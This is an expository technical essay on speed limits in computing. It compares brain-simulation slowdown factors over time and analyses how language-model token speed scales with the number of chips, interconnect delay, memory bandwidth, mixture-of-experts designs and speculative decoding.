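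Yet dictation software already kept up with a speaker on a home computer in 1997. Its job was easier because it served one user, who had trained it on their own voice and spoke into a close microphone. By 2011 phones were sending any user's spoken requests to data centres and getting answers within seconds. This suggests that slow research systems took a little over a decade to reach everyday live use. But the recordings, vocabulary and accuracy all changed over that time, so an estimate of years per tenfold speed-up would mean little.

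Speech recognition is a better guide to how developers handle slowness than to how quickly it disappears. Speech recognition developers sold a less accurate system that ran in real time while the more accurate one was still slow. AI companies similarly offer faster, less capable options, such as small models or low reasoning settings, alongside their most capable models. Slowness mattered less for archives than for live speech because a broadcaster could process many recordings at once on separate machines.

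### How networked computers simulate a brain

Brain simulation is the closest precedent for a large AI system in one respect, which is that a big network of neurons doesn't fit on one machine. The nodes have to keep exchanging data while they work. Jordan, Ippen and colleagues (2018), in *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code*, describe how NEST, a widely used simulator, does this. In outline, most large simulations repeat the same cycle:

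1. The simulator spreads the neurons over the nodes. Each node stores the synapses, or connections, that lead into its own neurons.
2. Every node advances its neurons by one step, typically 0.1 or 1 millisecond of biological time. In the usual simplified model, a neuron's voltage rises with its inputs and gradually leaks away. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike.
3. The nodes send each other the identities of the neurons that fired.
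4. Each node looks up which of its own neurons those spikes reach, and adds them to the inputs after the delay that the signal would have in a brain.
5. The next step begins once the spikes that it depends on have arrived.

The exchange sets a minimum slowdown factor. Suppose that it takes *c* seconds, that it happens once every *d* seconds of biological time, and that the nodes can't do other work meanwhile. Then

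slowdown factor ≥ *c* / *d*

With an exchange every 0.1 milliseconds and a delay of 5 microseconds, typical of an older InfiniBand interconnect, the factor can't fall below 0.05. A modern link with a delay of 0.5 microseconds lowers the limit to 0.005. In *Constructive community race*, Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) want simulations 100 times faster than real time, which leaves one microsecond per step for computing and communication combined. GPUs add a further delay because starting a piece of work on one takes at least 2.5 microseconds. The GeNN simulator does this four times per step, which alone keeps its factor at about 0.1 or above.

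In the largest simulations, the delay of a single message accounts for only a small part of the slowdown. If each step covers 1 millisecond and the simulation runs 65 times slower than real time, a step takes 65 milliseconds, about 130,000 times the delay of a modern link. The simulation spends most of that time handling the large number of messages and fetching synapse data scattered across memory.

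*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured the messages in a simulation of 86 billion neurons on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. Each node runs 16 processes, and the average process had spikes to send to about 19,000 others, but the average message held only 357 bytes. Links reach their full bandwidth with packets of several kilobytes, so messages that small would use about 4% of it. A message takes 1.07 microseconds to cross a single hop, so a process that sent 19,000 of them one after another, waiting each time, would need about 20 milliseconds. In practice many messages travel at once, but they compete for the same links.

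Placing connected neurons on the same node helps only partly, because a cortical neuron gets about half of its inputs from distant areas. In *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of wiring by building an artificial brain in which each region was connected to only two neighbours. It ran much faster than a network of the same size with realistic wiring. The cerebellum is also easier to divide among nodes because its structure is regular and repetitive. Lu and colleagues list a model of a cat-sized cerebellum, with a billion neurons, that ran slightly faster than real time in 2019.

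Older simulators sent every spike to every node. This works on small machines, where a typical neuron has targets on all the nodes. But Jordan and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 targets per neuron and well over 10,000 nodes, a given spike most likely has no target on a given node, yet the node still has to check it. The checking time then grows with the size of the whole network. They instead sent each spike only to the nodes that contain its targets.

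Feng and colleagues also bundle small messages that share part of their route, and they make use of the brain's own signal delays. A spike in their model has on average 76 steps before it must arrive, so a node can send it early and compute in the meantime. These changes made the whole simulation run 59 to 262% faster than with standard communication software.

There is a limit to how many processors can speed up a simulation, and it depends on how much work each node has between exchanges. Feng and colleagues used 11.2 million cores, and going from 4,608 to 18,432 nodes made their whole-brain simulation about 3.8 times faster, close to the ideal of 4. A half-size brain on the same 18,432 nodes reached only 71% of the ideal gain, because each node had too little computing left to hide the communication. Végh (2020), in *How Deep the Machine Learning Can Be*, extends Amdahl's law by counting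 communication and waiting as sequential work. He argues that keeping all processors on one shared biological clock reduces their efficiency by orders of magnitude, and that beyond a critical number, adding processors makes a system slower. He estimates this number at slightly under 10 million, which was too low for Feng and colleagues' whole-brain simulation.

Real time is also harder to reach than an average factor of 1 suggests. A simulator that controls a robot, for example, has to process all the spikes in one step before the next is due, as *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) points out. Neurons often fire in bursts, so the machine needs enough capacity for the busiest step.

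### Growth in size

The record for simulation size has moved much faster than the record for speed. In 2012, IBM reported a simulation with 65 billion neurons that ran 388 times slower than real time. Later that year, Wong, Preissl and colleagues described one in *10^14* (2012) with 530 billion neurons and about as many synapses as a human brain. It had over eight times as many synapses as the first and ran 1,542 times slower than real time, or about four times slower than the first. They stressed that this was a test of a computer design, not a realistic model of the brain. The machine drew 7.9 megawatts, according to *Integration of nanoscale memristor synapses in neuromorphic computing architectures* (2013), so one simulated second used about 3,400 kilowatt-hours.

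A year later a Japanese and German team simulated 1.73 billion neurons on Japan's K computer. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) reports that each simulated second took 40 minutes. The team's leader, Markus Diesmann, said that computers about a hundred times more powerful could simulate the whole brain neuron by neuron. He hoped to see such machines within a decade, but did not forecast how fast the simulation would run. He was about right on size, since Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons in 2023, on a machine well short of that power, though with fewer synapses per neuron than a real brain has.

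The table lists the main large runs. A dash means that the source gives no figure.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Nodes | Slowdown factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, first run of 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | – | 388 | Lu and colleagues |
| IBM, second run of 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 98,304 | 1,542 | Wong and colleagues |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 | 2,400 | RIKEN |
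| K computer, cortex, by 2019 | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 63,504 | 322 | Lu and colleagues |
| K computer, cerebellum, by 2019 | 68 billion | – | 82,944 | 416 | Lu and colleagues |
| Chinese GPU cluster, whole brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 3,503 | 65–119 | Lu and colleagues |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 | – | Feng and colleagues |
| LineShine, whole brain, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 | – | Feng and colleagues |

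The factor for 2023 is a range because it depends on how active the simulated brain is. It was 65 when neurons fired 7 times per second on average and 119 when they fired 30 times per second, since more spikes mean more messages and updates.

Much of the speed-up in the table between 2013 and 2023 may come from a simpler simulation. The slowdown factor fell from 2,400 to 65 while the number of synapses rose 4.6-fold, a tenfold speed-up about every six years even before allowing for the extra synapses. But the 2013 simulation advanced in steps of 0.1 milliseconds and the 2023 one in steps of 1 millisecond, so the later one computed a tenth as many steps per simulated second. The synapses in the 2013 simulation, which ran on the K computer, could also change with activity, as they do in learning, which takes extra time and memory.

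The two cortex runs on the K computer are a better comparison, because the hardware was the same. The later run had 2.4 times as many synapses and used three quarters of the nodes, but was still over seven times faster. That is an 18-fold gain in synapses simulated per second of computing. The gain came partly from better software and partly from the network's structure, since the 2013 network had random connections, the worst case for communication, while connections in the later one depended on distance.

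### Growth in speed at a fixed size

The best record of speed comes from the small cortical network that Kurth and colleagues simulated, which researchers have used as a benchmark since 2014. Senk and colleagues have collected the results. The next table includes only simulations of the full network, which has 300 million synapses. SpiNNaker is a British computer built from many small, low-power processors for brain simulation. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the user can rewire.

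| Year | System | Nodes | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Original simulation | – | several hundred |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 6 | 20 |
| 2018 | NEST on ordinary processors | 12 | 2.5 |
| 2018 | GeNN on a GPU | 1 | 1.8 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker | 12 | 1 |
| 2021 | GeNN on a GPU | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2022 | NEST on ordinary processors | 2 | 0.53 |
| 2022 | IBM's FPGA computer | 345 | 0.25 |
| 2023 | GeNN on a GPU | 1 | 0.27 |
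| 2023 | neuroAIx, an FPGA cluster | 35 | 0.05 |

"Several hundred" stands for the several minutes per simulated second that the model needed at first. If that means three to five minutes, the factor was 180 to 300. The years needed for a tenfold speed-up are then the length of a period divided by the base-10 logarithm of the gain:

| Series | Slowdown factor | Period | Years per tenfold speed-up |
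|---|---|---|---|
| Best system of any kind, up to real time | 180–300 to 1 | 2014–2019 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Best system of any kind, later years | 1.8 to 0.05 | 2018–2023 | 3.2 |
| GeNN on a single GPU | 1.8 to 0.27 | 2018–2023 | 6 |
| NEST on ordinary processors | 2.5 to 0.53 | 2018–2022 | 6 |
| Desktop chess at champion level | 20–250 to 1 | 1997–2006 | 4–7 |

Buying newer general-purpose chips and updating the software gave a tenfold speed-up about every six years. The faster rates came from designing hardware and software around this one model. SpiNNaker became 20 times faster in a year on the same type of chip, partly because it used twice as many nodes but mostly because the neurons were better arranged on its processors. The neuroAIx cluster was five times faster than IBM's FPGA machine, although it had a tenth as many nodes and its chips had equally fine circuits. Its designers had customised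 the network between the chips. Senk and colleagues note that ordinary processors take longer just to communicate between nodes than neuroAIx takes to run the entire simulation.

These rates may overstate the field's progress, because they follow the best published result each year and groups with disappointing results have less reason to publish. Senk and colleagues also timed only the running phase of their simulations, not the building of the network, and they expect models whose synapses learn to be slower.

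BrainScaleS, a German system, gives each neuron its own analogue circuit and runs about 10,000 times faster than real time. So far, only a reduced version of the benchmark network fits on it.

Larger networks have not kept up with these gains. A simulation of a square centimetre of cortex, with 27 billion synapses, ran about 30 times slower than real time on 1,024 processor cores in *Scaling of a large-scale simulation of synchronous slow-wave and asynchronous awake-like activity* (2019). A model of 32 visual areas in the macaque brain still ran far slower than real time in 2025. *Real-time cortical simulations* (2018) found that the interconnect limited how large a network could run in real time. Adding nodes provides memory for a larger network but also increases the number of messages sent at each simulation step.

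For present AI, the benchmark shows that engineers can eliminate a slowdown factor of a few hundred in about five years if the task stays fixed and several groups compete to speed it up. It also shows how much they can gain by fitting the network to the workload. The communication problem is less comparable. A brain simulation sends tiny, unpredictable messages to thousands of recipients but can often deliver them many steps later. When a language model is split over several chips, the messages are larger and follow a fixed pattern, so the hardware handles them far more efficiently. But each layer needs the results of the one before, which leaves much less time to hide the delay. The slowdown factor of 65 for a simulated brain therefore can't be used to estimate how slow a large AI model would be.

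### Whole brain emulation as a slow first system

If the first AI with human abilities were a copy of a human brain, it would very probably start out slow. Making such a copy, called whole brain emulation, would mean scanning a particular brain and simulating it in enough detail that the simulation thinks and behaves as the person did. In 2023, the simulation by Lu and colleagues still ran 65 times slower than real time at its lowest activity level, though some readers of IBM's 2012 results had expected real-time simulation before long.

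At that speed, an emulated person would take almost 22 days of continuous running to complete an eight-hour working day. The operator couldn't easily make up for this by running more copies, since each would occupy 3,503 nodes and 14,012 GPUs. A slow language model can share its chips among many requests, but this emulation would have both low serial speed and low throughput.

An actual emulation would probably need much more computing than these simulations, though nobody knows how much biological detail matters for thought. The synapses in Feng and colleagues' model never change, so it couldn't learn or form lasting memories the way a brain is thought to. Its neurons are also very simple. The 2025 mouse simulation on Fugaku used more detailed neurons and, by Feng and colleagues' figures for both machines, performed nearly 3,000 times as much arithmetic per neuron per second of running time.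 This ratio only roughly indicates how much computing the extra detail requires, because the two simulations may have advanced through biological time at different speeds.

A faster computer wouldn't supply the missing data either. Feng and colleagues based their model's wiring on brain scans that show how strongly regions are connected, but not which neurons connect to each other, and they describe the lack of detailed recordings as a key challenge. Emulation is therefore unlikely to be the first capable AI, though it is the clearest example of a system that would start far slower than real time. Language models already do a good deal of human work, and most of them do it without simulating firing neurons.

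## How much faster does one model run when it is spread over more chips?

Spreading a language model over more chips makes it run faster, but only up to a point. A simple calculation for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, puts the best number of Nvidia H100 chips at about 26. With that many, the model could generate about 234 tokens per second, ten times as many as on one chip. Adding more chips would slow it down because of the delay in the messages that the chips exchange at every layer. By 2026, better links and software had cut that delay enough that extra chips in the same rack rarely slowed a model down. But the speedup is still much smaller than the increase in the number of chips. In one test, a small model ran only 1.9 times as fast on eight chips as on one.

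### What a chip does for each token

On a single chip, reading the weights takes most of the time in each forward pass. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) calculates this reading time for Mistral 7B, a small open model. Its weights take up 14.2 gigabytes and a chip's caches hold only tens of megabytes, so the chip has to read the weights from memory for each token. An RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, reads 1,008 gigabytes per second, so it needs at least 14.1 milliseconds per token. The author's own program took 15.4 milliseconds, so the estimate is a good guide to real speeds.

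An H100 running Llama 3 70B would spend far less time on arithmetic than on reading the model's weights from memory. Each token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 1.4 × 10^11 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, so it would finish them in 0.14 milliseconds. But the weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and at 3.3 terabytes per second the chip would need 42 milliseconds to read them. (They wouldn't actually fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100.) The chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

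Operators fill this idle time by serving many requests in one batch, since the chip can use each weight for all of them after reading it once. According to *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), adding requests to a batch slows all of them only once the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. For 16-bit weights on an H100, that happens above about 300 requests.

Long inputs increase the amount of data the chips must read. The model stores some intermediate results for each earlier token, known as the KV cache, and reads them all again for each new token. Each request has its own cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache read per request. In Erdil's example, Mistral Large 2 with an input of 100,000 tokens reads 36 gigabytes of cache for each new token in each request. Its weights take up 244 gigabytes, so with seven such requests in a batch, the chips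 read more cache than weights.

### Splitting each layer over several chips

In pipeline parallelism, one of the two main ways to divide a model, each chip holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its result to the next chip. The chips read their weights one after another, so a single token takes at least as long as it would on one chip. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's work, concludes that operators gain from this method only if the model wouldn't otherwise fit in memory.

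Tensor parallelism gives each chip a slice of every layer. The chips read their slices at the same time, so eight chips can read the weights in an eighth of the time. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, and each number in the result is a sum of many products. A chip with a slice of the matrix can often compute only part of each sum, so the chips perform an all-reduce, in which they add up their partial results and all receive the total.

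No chip can start the next step until it has that total. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) notes that the chips stall during each all-reduce, because the small batches used for fast service leave too little other computation to do in the meantime. For one request, each message holds only 4 to 8 kilobytes in most leading models, according to *SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026). A link that carries 450 gigabytes per second could transmit 8 kilobytes in about 0.02 microseconds, but an all-reduce takes several microseconds or more, so nearly all of that time is delay rather than transmission.

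*Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) measured how much the network protocol affects speed when a model is split across two linked desktop machines. An all-reduce of 8 kilobytes took 143 microseconds over TCP, the ordinary internet protocol, and 27 microseconds with RDMA, which lets one machine write directly into another's memory. Llama 3.1 8B needs 64 all-reduces per token, two for each of its 32 layers, so the estimated time spent on them fell from 9.1 to 1.7 milliseconds per token. The measured saving was 7 to 11 milliseconds, depending on the precision of the weights. Switching from TCP to RDMA also changed the faster way to split the model from pipeline parallelism to tensor parallelism.

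### Steinhardt's rule

If messages between chips had no delay, operators could run a model at almost any speed by using their chips less efficiently. Steinhardt calculated in 2022 that each halving of efficiency makes the model four times as fast.

Suppose that engineers cut a matrix into square blocks of *m* rows and *m* columns, give each block to one chip, and process *b* requests together. Each chip then has three jobs:

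- It performs 2*m*²*b* arithmetic operations.
- It reads 2*m*² bytes of weights, and reads or writes 4*mb* bytes of inputs and outputs.
- It exchanges 4*mb* bytes with other chips.

Suppose the block and batch sizes are large enough for the chip to overlap the three jobs and stay fully busy with arithmetic. Dividing both *m* and *b* by *k* then cuts the arithmetic per chip by a factor of *k*³, but cuts the reading and the exchange by only *k*². The reading and the exchange now limit the speed, so the multiplication takes 1/*k*² of the time. Because the chip does 1/*k*³ of the arithmetic in that time, its arithmetic units run at 1/*k* of their former efficiency. With *k* = 2, the multiplication runs four times as fast at half the efficiency.

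The model now occupies four times as many chips and serves half as many requests at once. To keep the original number of requests running, the operator needs eight times as many chips. Together, those chips produce tokens only four times as fast, so each token costs twice as much.

Steinhardt estimated that one multiplication would take 4 to 5 microseconds in practice on A100 chips. A model with 160 multiplications in sequence, such as DeepMind's Chinchilla, would need about 0.7 milliseconds per forward pass. He put the delay at around 1.5 microseconds per multiplication and mostly left it out of his analysis. His total implies 4.4 microseconds per multiplication, including the 1.5-microsecond delay, which stays the same when the blocks get smaller, and 2.9 microseconds that shrink. Halving the efficiency would cut the 2.9 to 0.7, for a total of 2.2, so the speed would double rather than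 quadruple as the rule predicts. Halving it again would bring the total only to 1.7.

This calculation is still too favourable, because it holds the delay constant. In many networks an all-reduce takes longer the more chips take part.

### The best number of chips

Erdil's simplest model includes this growth. It leaves out network bandwidth and long inputs, and assumes that the batch is small enough for arithmetic to take no longer than reading:

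token time = *L* × *r* × *t* × 2(√*N* − 1) + *W* / (*N* × *B*)

The first part is the time the chips spend on exchanges. *L* is the number of layers, *r* is the number of all-reduces per layer that must run in sequence, *N* is the number of chips, and *t* is the hop time, the delay of one message between neighbouring chips.

The factor 2(√*N* − 1) is the number of hops in one all-reduce. Erdil assumes that engineers cut each matrix into a square grid of *N* blocks, so that only √*N* chips contribute to the same sum. These chips pass partial sums around a ring, and after √*N* − 1 hops each chip holds the finished total for one part of the result. They need another √*N* − 1 hops to share these totals with each other.

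The second part is the time it takes to read the weights, where *W* is their size in bytes and *B* is the memory bandwidth of one chip. Each chip reads only its own share, so this time is inversely proportional to *N*.

For Llama 3 70B, *L* is 80 and *W* is 140 gigabytes. Erdil sets *r* at 4 because each layer contains four matrix multiplications in sequence. Two are in attention, which relates the current token to earlier ones, and two are in the feedforward block that follows. With a hop time of 1 microsecond, *L* × *r* × *t* is 0.32 milliseconds. On H100 chips, *W* / *B* is 42.4 milliseconds.

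The best number of chips is the one at which the time added to the exchanges by another chip equals the time saved on reading. Setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives

*L* × *r* × *t* / √*N* = *W* / (*N*² × *B*)

and therefore

*N* = (*W* / (*L* × *r* × *t* × *B*))^(2/3) = (42.4 / 0.32)^(2/3) ≈ 26

The next table applies the formula to other numbers of chips.

| Chips | Exchanges (ms) | Reading (ms) | Token time (ms) | Tokens per second |
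|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 24 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 10.6 | 11.2 | 89 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 154 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 219 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 235 |
| 64 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 194 |
| 256 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 102 |
| 1,024 | 19.8 | 0.04 | 19.9 | 50 |

Erdil gives the maximum as 234 tokens per second, and the difference is due to rounding. The last ten chips before the optimum add just 7% to the speed. With 1,024 chips, the model would run about as fast as it does on two.

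In this calculation, the fastest set-up costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. Erdil calls that unrealistic. Large batches also take time to transmit over real networks, so an operator who wants speed has to serve fewer requests at once, which raises the cost per token much further.

### Delay, bandwidth and model size

Putting the best *N* back into the formula gives the shortest possible token time. For large models it is roughly

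shortest token time ≈ 3 × (*L* × *r* × *t*)^(2/3) × (*W* / *B*)^(1/3)

Delay matters more than memory bandwidth because it has the larger exponent. Halving the hop time cuts the token time by about 37%, while doubling the memory bandwidth cuts it by about 21%. By the full formula, Llama 3 70B would go from 235 tokens per second to about 360 with half the hop time, or to about 310 with double the bandwidth. Storing each weight in half as many bytes has the same effect as doubling the bandwidth, because the chips then have half as much to read.

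Groq's chips offer a partial check on whether speed grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth. They keep the weights in on-chip memory, which supplies up to 80 terabytes per second, 24 times as much as an H100's memory. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, and Erdil found that Groq was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using Nvidia chips. Bandwidth matters more for long inputs, because the chips must read the caches as well as the weights.

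The formula also shows that depth slows a model more than width. Doubling the number of layers, with each layer the same size, doubles the shortest token time. Doubling the width of the layers quadruples the number of weights but adds no all-reduces, so the time rises by a factor of only about 1.6.

When developers enlarge a model, they usually add layers as well as weights. If the number of layers grows as the fourth root of the number of weights, as it roughly did in one well-known family of models, the first factor in the formula grows as the 1/6 power of the number of weights and the second as the 1/3 power. The time per token then grows as the square root of the number of weights. A model with 100 times as many weights would take ten times as long per token if each model ran on its best number of chips.

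This holds for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Erdil compares the square-root rule with Google's measurements of its PaLM models on its own chips. The best times per token were 4 milliseconds with 8 billion weights, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion. Starting from the smallest model, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the two larger ones. On Nvidia chips, the fastest provider in 2024 served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second. From that speed, the rule predicts 135 tokens per second for the 70-billion-weight model, which the fastest provider served at about 150. Erdil warns against reading too much into the agreement, because the formula leaves out several effects that should slow large models further but seem to cancel out in practice.

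### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the feedforward block of a layer is divided into many parts, called experts, and only a few of them are used for each token. Qwen3.5-397B-17B, for example, stores 397 billion weights but uses only 17 billion per token. For a single request, the chips need to read only the weights in use, so the model can run much faster than a dense one of the same total size.

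The advantage shrinks in a batch because different requests need different experts. If each token uses one in *s* of the experts, chosen at random, a batch of *b* tokens needs an average of 1 − (1 − 1/*s*)^*b* of them. When *s* is 16, a single token needs 6% of the experts, 16 tokens need 64%, and 64 tokens need 98%. This design therefore speeds up a fast service with few users more than a cheap service with many.

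Engineers can also use expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips. A chip then sends a token's data only to the chips that hold the experts selected for that token. Once there are more chips than selected experts, adding chips hardly increases the amount of data sent, whereas in tensor parallelism that amount keeps growing. But a chip with a popular expert gets more work than the others, which have to wait for it.

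### Speculative decoding

The formulas so far assume one forward pass per token. Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of each pass of the large model by having a small, fast model guess ahead. It works as follows:

1. The small model writes a few tokens, say five, one after another. The program records the probability *q* that the small model gave to each.
2. The large model processes all five in a single forward pass and calculates the probability *p* that it would have given to each.
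3. The program goes through the five in order and accepts each with probability *p*/*q*, or with certainty if *p* is larger than *q*.
4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it. It then draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small one, in proportion to the difference *p* − *q*.
5. The small model continues from the new end of the text.

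The large model can check five tokens in one pass because it already has all of them as input. It reads its weights once and performs one set of all-reduces for the whole group. The extra arithmetic adds little time as long as the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. In a very large batch they are already busy, so the speedup is much smaller.

The text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone, even though the small model makes the proposals. The small model proposes a given token with probability *q*, and the program accepts it with probability *p*/*q* or 1, whichever is smaller. The token therefore enters the text this way with a probability equal to the smaller of *p* and *q*. If *p* is smaller, this already matches the large model's probability. If *q* is smaller, the probability is short by *p* − *q*, and the replacements in step 4 add exactly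 this difference.

Suppose the small model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, while the large model gives each 0.5. The program accepts "cat" five out of every seven times the small model proposes it, so "cat" appears with probability 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. It always accepts "dog", which contributes 0.3. In the remaining 0.2 of cases, it rejects "cat" and substitutes "dog", which brings the probability of "dog" to 0.5 as well.

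The time this saves depends on how often the large model accepts a guess. The average round yields (1 − *α*^*g*) / (1 − *α*) tokens, where *α* is the acceptance probability and *g* is the number of guesses per round. Erdil measured acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. At a rate of 0.8, a round of five guesses yields an average of 3.4 tokens.

By the square-root rule, a model with 8 billion weights needs about 0.14 times as long per token as one with 405 billion. Five guesses by the small model and one check by the large one then take 5 × 0.14 + 1 = 1.7 times as long as one pass of the large model. This produces 3.4 tokens, so the time per token falls to 1.7 / 3.4 = 0.5 times that of the large model alone. If the acceptance rate were 0.7, the time per token would fall only to about 0.6 times.

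Erdil's fuller model gives almost the same result for this pair, a rise from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a similar price. The gain is smaller for Llama 3 70B because the 8-billion-parameter model has less of a speed advantage over it. Erdil puts this gain at 66%, but the two set-ups in his table run at 69 and 95 tokens per second, a difference of only 38%.

Each extra guessed token helps less than the one before, because one wrong token makes everything after it useless. Some newer drafting models predict several positions at once. This is fast, but each prediction ignores the tokens chosen for earlier positions, so later guesses fail more often. Oda, Mathieu and colleagues (2026), in *Trees from Marginals*, added a small model that takes the earlier choices into account and arranges the guesses in a tree of alternative continuations, which the large model checks in one pass. On a single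 Nvidia B200 chip, this made Qwen3.6-27B 4.08 times as fast as ordinary decoding and 16.3% faster than a well-tuned version of the older drafting method. A single chip needs no all-reduces, so the gain came from reading the weights less often.

### Ceilings in Erdil's fuller model

Erdil's fuller model replaces the single hop time with Nvidia's estimates for its communication software. By these estimates, every all-reduce takes a fixed 6.8 microseconds, plus a network delay of 1.2 microseconds for each additional participating chip within a node and 10 microseconds each time the number of participating nodes doubles. Starting each matrix multiplication takes another 4 microseconds.

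For eight chips in one node, this comes to about 13 microseconds per all-reduce and multiplication, or 4.2 milliseconds per token for a model with 80 layers. The simple formula gives 1.2 milliseconds for the same eight chips. The fuller model also accounts for network bandwidth, caches and real programs running below a chip's rated speed.

The table compares the ceilings. The fuller model's ceilings assume one request at a time and speculative decoding with Llama 3 8B at an acceptance rate of 0.8. The details of GPT-4's design come from an unconfirmed 2023 report.

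| Model | Simple formula: tokens per second (chips) | Fuller model: tokens per second (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 966 (11) | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 234 (26) | 189 (24) |
| GPT-3 | 148 (42) | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | – | 122 (48) |
| PaLM 540B | 86 (79) | – |
| GPT-4 | 56 (173) | 106 (460) |
| Mixtral 8x22B, mixture of experts | – | 199 (125) |
| DeepSeek-V3, mixture of experts | – | 215 (14) |

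The fuller model uses one-byte weights for Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, so the two columns don't compare identical set-ups. Although DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, its ceiling is higher than that of the much smaller Llama 3 70B because it uses only a small share of its weights for each token.

Operators rarely run a model at its maximum speed. The set-up that Erdil considers the best compromise for Llama 3 70B uses seven chips for 136 requests and gives each user 107 tokens per second.

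The speeds that providers offered in 2024 were of the same order of magnitude as the simple formula's ceiling. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips reached 64% of that ceiling for Llama 3 70B and 41% for Llama 3 8B, although Erdil had not fitted the formula to such data. Under the fuller model, the leading provider could not have offered its combination of speed and price for Llama 3 70B without speculative decoding or a similar method. Speculative decoding would make that combination possible, but Erdil acknowledges that the provider may instead have had faster communication software than he assumed. Public prices and speeds aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

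### Linked racks and fused software

In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 chips, switches connect every chip to every other, so the chips no longer have to pass partial sums around a ring. Each chip can send its partial results to all the others at once and add up what it receives. This takes one round of messages, however many chips take part. A second method takes two rounds but sends less data. In the first round, each chip adds up one share of the results, and in the second it sends that total to the others.

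Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026), in *Every μs Matters*, calculated the shortest time that the hardware allows for an all-reduce in such a rack. The processor reads the data from its chip's cache (0.306 microseconds) and sends it to another chip (0.792), whose processor reads it from cache (0.306), for a total of 1.404 microseconds. The team's new software came within 7% of this limit for the smallest messages. On four chips, it averaged 2.37 microseconds for small messages, compared with 11.0 for Nvidia's older ring method. In a test with long inputs, where reading and arithmetic took most of the time, it cut the time per token for Llama 3.1 70B by 8.7%.

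If the time for an all-reduce, *t*ₐ, no longer depends on the number of chips, the formula becomes

token time = *L* × *r* × *t*ₐ + *W* / (*N* × *B*)

Adding chips now never slows the model down, but each added chip helps less than the last. Current software also needs only two all-reduces per layer, because engineers split the first matrix of each pair so that its outputs can stay on separate chips until they have been multiplied by the second. Erdil expected four on large numbers of chips, because he assumed engineers would then split the matrices in both directions.

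For Llama 3 70B, each token requires 160 all-reduces, which take 0.38 milliseconds at 2.4 microseconds each. A rack with 576 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth can read the weights in 0.24 milliseconds. The total is about 0.63 milliseconds per token, or 1,600 tokens per second, which is seven times Erdil's ceiling. Even if every all-reduce ran at the hardware limit and reading the weights took no time, the 160 all-reduces would still take 0.22 milliseconds. Without speculative decoding, an 80-layer model therefore could not exceed about 4,500 tokens per second on any number of these chips.

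Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, reached similar ceilings in a study of what hardware could achieve with ideal software. They assumed chips with a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second and inputs of about 4,000 tokens:

| Model | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 486 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Llama 3 405B | 86 | 290 | 776 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 | 196 | 661 |

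All figures are tokens per second for one user. They depend on fast all-reduces, which Davies and colleagues assume take 1.5 microseconds across more than 16 chips and 0.2 microseconds across fewer. Shen and colleagues have since roughly matched the first value for tiny messages, but the second is a seventh of the shortest time they found to be physically possible on a GB200. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 are probably too low for a single user, because they are calculated as if all the model's weights were read for every token. Davies and colleagues conclude that hardware designers could easily achieve more than 2,000 tokens per second. More than 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter inputs or methods that produce several tokens at once.

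Measured speeds are well below these ceilings. Taneja and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on Nvidia's H200 chips with a "megakernel", software that fuses the whole forward pass into one program so that the chip doesn't have to start each operation separately. One chip took 2.73 milliseconds per token and eight took 1.43. All-reduces accounted for 30% of the time on eight chips. Without them a token would still have taken about 1.0 milliseconds, nearly three times the 0.34 that perfect division of the work would give. The remaining gap comes from delays inside each chip and from memory bandwidth that the program can't fully use when each chip has so little to read. Neither Erdil's simple formula nor the one with a constant all-reduce time includes these losses, so the 1,600 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B is an upper limit and would be a poor forecast.

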